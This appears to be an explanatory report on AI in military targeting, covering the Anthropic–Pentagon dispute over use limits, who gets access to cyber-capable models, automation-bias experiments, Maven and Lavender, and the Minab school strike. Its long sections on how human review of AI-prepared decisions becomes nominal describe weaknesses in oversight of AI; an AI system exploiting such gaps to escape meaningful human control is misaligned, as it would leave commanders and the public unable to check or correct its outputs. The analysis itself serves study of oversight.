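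Anthropic can answer that it never asked to run the military. It stated its limits before the Pentagon signed, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A limit that both sides know about in advance is very different from a refusal in the middle of a battle, though the telephone call would come close to one. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* also quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denying any interest in the two forbidden uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons without human involvement. Accepting the limits would then have changed little in practice, but the Pentagon objected to needing a supplier's permission at all.

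Limiting a buyer to "lawful" uses is also a weaker restriction than it sounds when the buyer's own lawyers are the first to interpret the word and a court may not rule for months. A supplier that refuses to take part in mass surveillance can object at the time of sale, before anyone has been harmed.

Anthropic's best argument is the size of the punishment. Losing a $200 million contract is an ordinary business risk, but the company told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the association. Other developers could see what refusing the Pentagon might cost them, and some would probably give in without being threatened.

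Each side accused the other of wanting power nobody could check. Hegseth said Anthropic's true aim was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In an essay in January, Amodei had called for firm limits on what democratic governments may do with AI, to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

For now, the charge against Anthropic is the weaker of the two. In June, Michael said the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, with minimal disruption, MeriTalk reports. A company has little veto power if its customer can replace it in a few months. That would change if one developer got far ahead of the others, because its refusal could then deprive the state of something no one else sells. The government's power to punish suppliers doesn't depend on whether one developer is far ahead.

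### Who decides who gets the most dangerous models?

Developers also exercise power by choosing who may use a model at all. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a project to use its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed senior officials from several agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model, and later gave government partners access. Amodei discussed collaboration with senior White House officials on 17 April, and news outlets reported around then that the National Security Agency and NASA had started using Mythos. Seven weeks earlier, Trump had promised that the government would never do business with Anthropic again, but Lin had suspended his order in March.

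OpenAI made a similar choice when it planned to reserve GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions for a few testers. The company wrote the safety framework, judged the model against it and decided who would get access. Irregular helped test Astra's capabilities, but this testing was not a review of who should have access.

A good reason to restrict these models is that a general release would also help attackers, but someone has to choose who gets access. Suppose a model can find flaws in the control software of 1,000 power companies, and its developer has enough staff to work with only 40. Those 40 can repair their systems first, while the other 960 wait for a wider release or a comparable open-weight model. The developer might choose the largest companies, the most vulnerable ones or its existing customers. It could defend any of these choices, but a small power company that disagrees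 has nobody to appeal to.

Officials who are briefed can object, and a developer that wants government contracts will probably listen. But the officials have no vote, and the power companies take no part in the discussion. If officials did choose the users, they might favour their own intelligence agencies, which have reasons to leave some flaws unrepaired. A public rule for selecting users, with a way to challenge the result, would deal with both problems better than moving a private decision from the developer to officials.

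### Can companies be trusted to limit their own power?

In his statement of 26 February, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He added that Anthropic had never tried to restrict the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". On this view, a company may decide what it sells but should not direct what an army does. The distinction is reasonable, but it becomes less clear when the product itself does the military planning.

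He has an obvious interest in this argument. Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer, and his warnings about governments support leaving some control with companies like his. In an internal memo that later became public, he dismissed the safety terms of OpenAI's new deal with the Pentagon as "safety theater". He may have been right, but OpenAI had just won business that Anthropic was losing.

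Anthropic expected to lose a great deal of money by refusing, which suggests that the refusal was not just a marketing exercise. But refusing did not ruin the company. According to the National Law Review article, the appeals court cited reports valuing it at over $900 billion since the exclusion. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how a developer would behave if keeping its principles threatened its survival.

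A company's promise of restraint is a weak check, even when it is sincere, because the company can change it. During the negotiations, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use but refused to drop two, and nobody outside the company had the right to decide which ones it kept.

### What happens when the company and the state agree?

The market and the courts can restrain a company that needs revenue and has rivals, but they are much less able to restrain one with a large lead. Citizens can vote a government out, challenge it in court and ask their representatives to investigate it. But they can't easily switch to another government, and the government has soldiers and can classify its records.

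The checks on the state had mixed success in this dispute. Hegseth wrote to congressional committees about the designation, as the law required, but his letters did not say which less drastic measures he had considered. Lin suspended the government's actions within a month, though her final ruling took six months. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed limited financial harm to one company against judges managing the supply of AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. By the time the appeals court ruled on the legal questions in September, the Pentagon had replaced most of the affected systems.

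A supplier's refusal is also a weaker check on the state than it looks, because the government can ask other suppliers. Suppose four developers could do a job, and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing on principle. The chance that all four refuse is about 6%. Even if each has a 90% chance of refusing, the government has about a one in three chance of finding a willing supplier. Important limits therefore belong in law, where they would bind every supplier and the government. Until then, the public can at least learn from a refusal what the government asked for.

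That benefit disappears when the company and the state work as one. The state has less reason to investigate a company that gives it everything it wants, and the company has less reason to refuse a state that protects it from competitors. The company can keep its methods secret for commercial reasons, and the state can classify how it uses them. The Defense Production Act could have forced Anthropic into something like this arrangement, but a profitable contract with no restrictions could achieve it with less public attention.

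Courts and voters would still have their formal powers, but they would first have to learn of something to object to. Even Anthropic did not see Michael's memorandum until after it had sued. A company that had accepted every term would have had no reason to sue, and the emails about surveillance and autonomous weapons might never have become public.

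## Why do people lose control of decisions that machines prepare faster than they can check?

Secrecy can keep courts and voters from checking a decision, but even the official who signs it may have little control over it. An officer who must approve every strike on a building is formally in charge. But if an AI system picked the building and summarised the evidence, and she has seventeen seconds to look at the summary, she can do little more than sign.

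### What does AI speed up?

The idea of a decision cycle comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, who called it the "OODA loop", for observe, orient, decide and act. Orienting means working out what the observations mean.

*Influence strategies*, an article on Slightly East of New, a website about Boyd's ideas, explains that he had used the phrase "OODA loop" since the 1970s but did not define it on paper until the mid-1990s. His sketch was more complicated than four steps in a row. *The OODA Loop and Lean*, on the same site, describes orientation at the centre, shaped by culture, experience and new information, with a path leading straight from it to action. People often act on how they see a situation without making a separate decision. So if software does the orienting, it may settle much of the outcome before anyone reaches the "decide" step.

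Armies use the term "kill chain" for the sequence from finding a target to assessing the strike. AI can shorten every stage of it. It can search satellite images for unusual activity, match what it finds to known kinds of target, rank the targets, suggest weapons and compare images afterwards to assess the damage. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, on the Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting software. Stanley said the work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

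Suppose a headquarters used to spend six hours observing, three hours orienting, half an hour deciding and half an hour acting. The decision took 5% of a ten-hour cycle, so rushing it saved little time. AI then cuts observing and orienting to five minutes each and acting to twenty. The cycle now takes an hour, and the decision is half of it. A commander who wants to go even faster has to consider cutting the half hour in which people think.

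### In the loop, on the loop and out of it

A person "in the loop" approves each action, while a person "on the loop" watches and intervenes when something looks wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall results. This works for large numbers of decisions, but the reviewer learns of individual harms late. If nobody can intervene before the system takes an action, that action is out of human control, even if somebody reads the statistics a month later.

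These labels describe a person's place in the process, which doesn't always match how much the person controls. Suppose an air-defence system fires ten seconds after an alarm unless an officer stops it. The officer is on the loop, but if she needs thirty seconds to check whether the aircraft is an airliner, she can only stop every shot or allow every shot.

An officer who must approve each strike an AI proposes can still have no real control. If she approves all 900 strikes proposed in a month, automatic approval would have had the same result. This doesn't prove she is careless, because all the proposals may have been good. To find out, someone would have to include a few bad proposals and see whether she rejects them.

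Pete Hegseth, whose department operates Maven, told senators in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." That can be true even when the people who decide have little control. Lyngaas notes that the law makes commanders responsible for their targeting decisions but puts no explicit limits on where AI may be used in the kill chain. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

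### What does real control require?

An officer who has to approve a strike on a warehouse needs the original images and their dates as well as the software's summary. She needs time to look at them and enough competence to notice that the warehouse has a clinic's ambulance bay. She needs the authority to refuse without ruining her career. She also needs an alternative, such as another target or permission to wait, because otherwise refusing means leaving soldiers under fire with no help.

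If any one of these is missing, the approval can be meaningless. Extra time does not help an officer who cannot read the images, and an expert without authority can object but cannot stop the decision. Laws tend to cover only some of these conditions. According to The Conversation's *Human oversight of AI systems may not be as effective*, the EU's AI Act requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm certain biometric identifications. Those two people would still struggle to check an identification if they had only seventeen seconds each.

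*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives two more general tests. The system's behaviour must respond to a person's reasons, and it must be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. An officer who approves a summary she cannot check fails the second test, although her name is on the form.

### How many errors get through?

The time available for each case is

review time per case = reviewers × working minutes ÷ cases

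Twenty reviewers who each work twelve hours have 14,400 minutes a day between them. The table assumes that 5% of the machine's proposals are wrong and that reviewers catch fewer errors when they have less time. All the figures, including the catch rates, are illustrative.

| Cases a day | Time per case | Wrong cases | Share caught | Wrong cases approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 50 | 80% | 10 |
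| 5,000 | 2.9 minutes | 250 | 40% | 150 |
| 50,000 | 17 seconds | 2,500 | 10% | 2,250 |

When the number of cases rises from 1,000 to 5,000, the number of undetected errors rises fifteenfold, because there are five times as many errors and each is three times as likely to be missed.

The headquarters could restore the original review time at 5,000 cases by employing 100 reviewers. It could also wait for better software, but if reviewers catch 40% of errors, the machine would have to be wrong only once in 300 cases, instead of once in 20, to bring missed errors back to ten. Or it could sort the cases by risk. If the 500 most dangerous get twenty minutes each, the other 4,500 get just under a minute each. That is a sensible use of scarce time if the sorting is right. But if the same AI does the sorting, it may put a hospital it has mistaken for a barracks in the one-minute pile.

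### What do experiments on automation bias show?

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Most experiments test the first kind of mistake.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten more, with either ten or seven seconds to identify each aircraft. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, either fully tested or still in testing, and was right or wrong at random.

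People with the least background in AI switched after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Reliance on AI seems to increase with a little knowledge of it and decrease with a lot. Some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake. Participants were most likely to switch when the adviser was a fully tested human, so the study partly measured deference to advisers of any kind.

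Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Training may well explain the difference, but the cadets took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar, and no lives depended on the answers.

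Participants in both aircraft experiments gave their own answer before they saw the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that this order reduces over-reliance. An officer with a list of AI-generated targets sees the recommendation first, so she may defer more than the cadets did.

Professional experience only partly protects people from following a machine's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

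Studies with language models find similar effects. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for doctors whose recommendations were error-free. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the drop there was about 23 percentage points. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

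In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer tends to be wrong. According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, people who consulted the AI accepted its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80% of the time. Time pressure and incentives changed how well people did overall, but Shaw and Nave found that faulty AI lowered accuracy with or without them.

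A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. All four tested experts on realistic tasks, whereas many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer. Three studies did find the bias among experts doing realistic work, but their evidence for it was much weaker. The trials with radiologists and doctors are evidence that experts also defer to machines, but percentages from online puzzles probably overstate how often a trained officer would do so.

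None of these experiments measured how catch rates change between 1,000 and 5,000 cases a day, so the 80% and 40% in the table remain assumptions. The claim that catch rates fall as cases increase is better supported. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review of aviation, medicine and military work in which people under mental load were especially likely to skip independent checks. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort.

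More accurate software may even make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen 299 good proposals in a row may therefore be less likely to catch a bad one.

### When people trust the machine too little

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. If the crew had deferred to the system, everyone on board the airliner would have survived.

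Kahn and colleagues also report that both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals, 516 and 1,592, are close to the number of easier rounds with any AI advice (about 520 and 1,560). If they counted all those rounds, many of the "rejections" came from people who already had the right answer and kept it.

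*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that people can fail to use good advice. In a test of 50 doctors, access to a language model did not significantly improve their reasoning, even though the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access. Some of the doctors with access may have ignored good suggestions or not known how to ask for them.

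How far a reviewer should defer to the machine depends on which of them is right more often, and armies may not know. An article in War on the Rocks cites 2024 tests in which Maven identified 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. It says no one outside the programme can tell whether the gap has closed. It also warns that soldiers bypass systems they don't trust. A reviewer needs to know when the machine is likely to fail, and general advice to be more sceptical of it would have made the Vincennes crew's mistake more likely.

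### Who decides what the reviewer sees?

Reviewers can examine every proposal carefully and still miss errors in how the software prepared the choice. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* tells a fictional story in which algorithms scan satellite images of a town for a month and flag twelve sites as potential targets. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The analysts can argue about the trucks, but the software has already marked the building as suspicious. They are unlikely to look at a weapons store that the software did not flag.

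Summaries matter as much as lists. Suppose a camera shows eleven people entering a building, three of whom may be carrying rifles. An officer who reads only "armed group of three enters building" may approve a strike that she would refuse if the summary said "eleven people enter building, three possibly armed". Daitzman, in *When a Guess Becomes a Target*, argues that a decision can remain formally human even after software has summarised the wrong thing or obscured uncertainty. To catch such errors, the officer has to watch the video, which takes the time the summary was supposed to save.

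The software may also leave out an option. If it offers three ways to attack, the officer can reject two and feel that she has exercised judgment, though nobody has considered waiting until tomorrow. She also needs to be able to say that she does not know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people say this less often after receiving AI advice, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

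### What happens when nobody can do the work by hand?

An analyst who has studied satellite images for ten years can overrule the software because she knows what a barracks looks like. Her successor, who has only ever approved the software's findings, may have the same rank and the same right to reject them but much less basis for doing so. The mammogram experiment suggests how much this inexperience could matter, since very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the AI was wrong.

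There is less direct evidence that people lose skills this way, and most of it comes from learners. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) studied software engineering students and found that some stopped evaluating the AI's output and, when stuck, asked it for more help instead of repairing their own understanding. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* raises the same worry about trainee doctors, drawing partly on opinion pieces and surveys. These sources make it plausible that beginners will fail to develop judgment, but they are weaker evidence about whether experts lose it.

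An organisation can lose the skill of preparing decisions without software even if no individual forgets it, because experts retire and the organisation may have cut the staff who used to do the work. A commander who distrusts the software can then no longer ask people to prepare the case instead.

### Could faster analysis give people more time to think?

Supporters of AI in military command argue that machines should sort information so that people can concentrate on judgment. This can be right for a single urgent decision. If a missile will land in twenty minutes and AI identifies it in one minute instead of the fifteen that staff would need, the commander has nineteen minutes to decide instead of five.

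The argument is less secure when the headquarters can choose how many cases to handle. Take the same twenty people, but suppose that before AI each case needed 60 minutes of human preparation and 12 minutes of review. They could handle 200 cases a day. AI cuts the human part of preparation to 12 minutes. The time left for review is then

review time per case = 14,400 ÷ cases − 12

If the headquarters still handles 200 cases, each gets an hour of review, five times as much as before. At 600 cases, review falls back to 12 minutes each because the extra cases take up all the time saved. At 1,000, it falls to 2.4 minutes. So faster analysis improves judgment only if the time saved goes into review rather than more cases.

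Even 600 is an overestimate, because people who prepared a decision also partly checked it. A reviewer who starts from a finished file has to find the weaknesses that someone who spent an hour assembling the evidence would already know.

Armies have reasons not to use the time and staff that AI saves them to check its work, including the fear that an enemy will move faster. Kahn and colleagues write that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, needed twenty people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. That leaves few people to check the targets. The *War on the Rocks* article on Maven mentions a goal, announced by intelligence officials, of 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour. Twenty people dividing that work would have 72 seconds for each decision.

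AI could also help with the review. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that existing human oversight cannot work when targeting happens at machine speed, so allied governments should redesign it. It recommends that they agree now which judgments stay human and use the technology that speeds up targeting to improve oversight too. A trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, offers some support for using AI this way. Half of the doctors saw ChatGPT-5.1's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations.

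A traffic light takes a second to read, so it could work even at high volume. But if all the models rely on the same outdated map, they may all show green for the same wrong building, and someone still needs time to check the map. With the staff in the example, a headquarters has to stop at 600 cases to keep its old standard of review, even if the software has prepared 5,000.

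## What has happened where armed forces sped up targeting with AI?

Armies seldom publish how long their officers spend on each target or how many of the software's proposals they reject, so outsiders have to rely on accident inquiries, leaks and anonymous officials. One of the better-documented cases is more than twenty years old and involved much simpler software than today's.

### Patriot in 2003 and Lavender in Gaza

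During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado in March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing its pilot. Patriot's software classified objects on radar and could run much of an engagement automatically, though it was not AI in today's sense. It misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired.

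A British military inquiry found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. It also blamed a probable fault in the Tornado's friend-or-foe signal and the battery's poor communications, among other factors. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the aircraft had been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later recommended giving operators more control.

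Accounts differ on what Israel's Lavender system was for. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The army reportedly knew from a sample that about one in ten was marked wrongly. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, including some 3,700 people marked by mistake.

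The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine every target independently. That requirement does not show how long analysts spent on each target, and nobody outside the army can check the officers' account against military logs. The report is good evidence that some officers felt their approval was a formality, but weaker evidence of how many strikes came from the list.

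### How does Maven turn sensor data into targets?

The United States has said far more about its own system. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor.

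Maven combines images, radar signals and intelligence documents on a single map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around anything in the images that looks like a potential target, and a person then checks the label. For a chosen target, another algorithm ranks the aircraft and other forces that could strike it, and the user can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the strike and watch the result in the same program.

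Language models such as Claude let analysts ask questions about this data in ordinary English, and can also look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest what to do next. The Decoder cites a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, with coordinates, and ranked them by importance. It also cites a Guardian report that Palantir's system recommends weapons and assesses the legal grounds for a strike. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents but does not explain how the software ranks targets.

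Claude plays a smaller part than some headlines suggested. Defense One (2026) objects to accounts that treat the chatbot as the planner, because it is one component of a much larger system. This distinction matters when deciding whether to blame Anthropic or Palantir for a mistake, but it matters less to an officer who has to judge the finished recommendation.

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, because analysts used to spend most of their time collecting data rather than analyzing it. Drew Cukor, who first ran the project, put the share spent on collection at 97%. But CSIS's evidence is about productivity. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that image recognition made targeting ten times as fast and that language models added a fivefold increase. Neither figure measures how often the faster decisions were right.

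### How many targets did AI produce in Iran?

The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026, alongside Israeli attacks. Published figures for the campaign mix targets that software suggested with targets that forces struck.

The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), which relays the Post's report, says the US military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. War on the Rocks later made a different claim, that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the same period. According to the Post's report, the system suggested hundreds of targets, so some of the 1,000 struck may have come from elsewhere.

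| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hundreds | Targets that the system suggested | Washington Post, cited by The Decoder |
| 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck | Washington Post, relayed by The News International |
| 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets generated and ranked | War on the Rocks |
| 13,000 in 38 days | Strikes | Pentagon data, cited by War on the Rocks |
| 5,000 in one day | Targeting speed, with no claim that anyone struck them | Project Maven, cited by War on the Rocks |

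The 13,000 strikes averaged about 340 a day. They may have hit far fewer than 13,000 targets, because forces can strike the same target several times. The article attributes the total to Pentagon data without naming a document, so outsiders cannot check how the Pentagon counted.

The figure of 5,000 is Project Maven's later claim about its own speed. It equals more than two weeks of strikes at the campaign's average rate. If it is accurate, the software can now prepare targets much faster than US forces struck them in Iran, and any limit on the number of strikes will have to come from people, weapons or orders.

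CSIS says 1,000 targets in a day was ten times what was possible before Maven, which implies an old limit of about 100. But War on the Rocks says the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which suggests the US managed several hundred a day without Maven. CSIS may mean a narrower kind of targeting, but it doesn't say so.

A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that rate does not show how long each target was reviewed. Many people work at once, and planners had been developing potential targets in Iran for years. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that they also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. Some of the 1,000 may have had months of scrutiny and others very little.

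### Did AI have any part in the strike on the school at Minab?

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children.

The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. The New York Times (2026) found that the school was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images also showed three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the military develop targets, still labelled the building as military in the data it passed to Central Command. Officers there used that data to create the coordinates for the strike.

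At least one analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says the analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Officers are supposed to check old data against recent imagery. In March, the people briefed on the investigation did not know why nobody had done so.

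Officials told the Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they thought was an ordinary human mistake. The CIA made a similar error in 1999, when it used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting airstrike killed three people.

Bloomberg later reported that AI had played a larger part in the strike. Pentagon investigators found that heavy dependence on AI had contributed to it, along with faulty intelligence and old imagery, according to Hindustan Times' summary of the report, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information, which would be a case of automation bias.

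Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had failed. Both claims could be true, since software can work as its maker promised while its users rely on it for a check that nobody built. After the attack, Palantir built tools to review the intelligence behind targets again and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed.

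CNN's sources gave a different account. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, they said the Pentagon's target-development platform did have alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but people ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts may be right if the alerts appeared in a program other than Maven. If they appeared in Maven, the officers erred by ignoring the software, which is nearly the opposite of trusting it too much. More alerts would help in the case Bloomberg describes, but would probably do little in the one CNN describes.

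According to the investigators' reported findings, people used AI among other tools to prepare the strike, and some of them seem to have trusted it to catch an error that it missed. Nothing published shows that an AI system selected the school or that a weapon fired without human approval. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people made the final decisions about what to attack and when.

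The officials who spoke to Bloomberg also said that haste contributed, because the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets. Leaders made that choice, although Maven may have made such a large assault seem practical. The number of strikes alone would not have shown this, because more strikes produce more mistakes even when the quality of checks stays the same. An army that wrongly identifies 1% of its targets will make one such mistake in 100 strikes and ten in 1,000. To show that faster targeting made the checks worse, investigators would need to compare this campaign's error rate with that of a slower one.

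Maven might help prevent some mistakes of this kind, because it has replaced several older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). An analyst's note about a playground is less likely to get lost if everyone uses the same system. But if that system mislabels a building, everyone who consults it sees the same mistake, and there are fewer separate records to contradict it.

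Two outside bodies have criticised the people who ordered and prepared the attack, on grounds that don't depend on whether AI was involved. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and in a strike on the town of Lamerd that killed 22 people.

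### What happened to the staff who were meant to prevent civilian harm?

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to reduce civilian deaths. The plan included training for "red teams", groups outside the normal planning process who look for mistakes, including misidentified targets. Such a team might have questioned whether a site with a playground was a naval base.

The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported in May that the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives by February 2025. That month, two senior officials proposed large cuts. The secretary never announced a decision, but the work stopped. The Army ended funding for a database of civilian-harm incidents and for red-team instructors, and many of the specialists left or moved to other jobs. The plan's steering committee had not met since December 2024.

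The inspector general warned that the department might no longer be complying with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. He recommended a plan to meet the law's requirements, but the under secretary for policy did not accept that a plan was needed. The Pentagon told Stars and Stripes (2026) that it was still reviewing the programme and remained committed to minimising civilian harm.

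The cuts also affected the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which advises commanders and studies past mistakes. It had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of the year, according to The Intercept (July 2026). The article also reports that the Pentagon is developing an AI assistant to speed up the assessment of civilian harm. This could help nine people assess far more cases. But if the assistant relies on the same records as the targeting staff, it may repeat their mistake and conclude that the dead were at a military site.

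The inspector general did not investigate Minab, so his report cannot show that the cuts caused the strike. The officials Bloomberg cited did list the loss of civilian-protection staff among the problems. But the school had been mislabeled years before the cuts. Restoring the staff would have given the military another chance to notice the error, but they might still have missed it.

The loss of staff and records also makes it harder to count mistakes. According to The Intercept, the commander of the Iran campaign said in May that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The abandoned database was meant to help with such checks. An army that cannot confirm its mistakes cannot calculate an error rate, so it has no good way to tell whether faster targeting is making its decisions worse.

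### Faster tools and fewer people to test them

*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, June 2026) describes software agents that would suggest targets to commanders. A commander who gets options within seconds can still take longer to choose. The speed could even help, if a commander who dislikes the first list can get another without waiting a day. But each new list also needs checking, and the tool does not supply more people to do that.

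The Pentagon also has fewer people to test such tools. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the department's independent testing office roughly in half, War on the Rocks reports, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The department's January AI strategy calls for adopting new frontier models within 30 days of release. A model that changes every few months needs repeated testing, because results for one version may not apply to the next.

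Oliverio reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that targeting may move faster than people can verify it. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. They could explain why signing off on a target might not amount to control, but none represented the Pentagon or Palantir, whose staff were best placed to say how many minutes signing off took.

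### Does the Pentagon's rule cover software that recommends targets?

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last updated in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Under the directive, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires testing and training, and many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

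The department's policy of "appropriate" human judgment does not require a person to approve every shot. What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation, so a ship might fire automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises. This flexibility is reasonable because a missile can arrive within a minute, too soon for long deliberation. The flexibility also lets the department decide how much judgment is enough.

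The directive suits a system like Patriot, where the software, the missile and the operator's screen belong to one weapon that engineers can test together, but it is a poor fit for Maven. The missiles that hit Minab flew to coordinates that officers had created, so the target would count under the directive as one that people selected, whether the officers had studied the building for a week or approved a label in five seconds. A drone that chose its own target could face a review by senior officials, but software does not become an autonomous weapon by proposing 1,000 targets for people to approve. The laws of war still apply to strikes on those targets.

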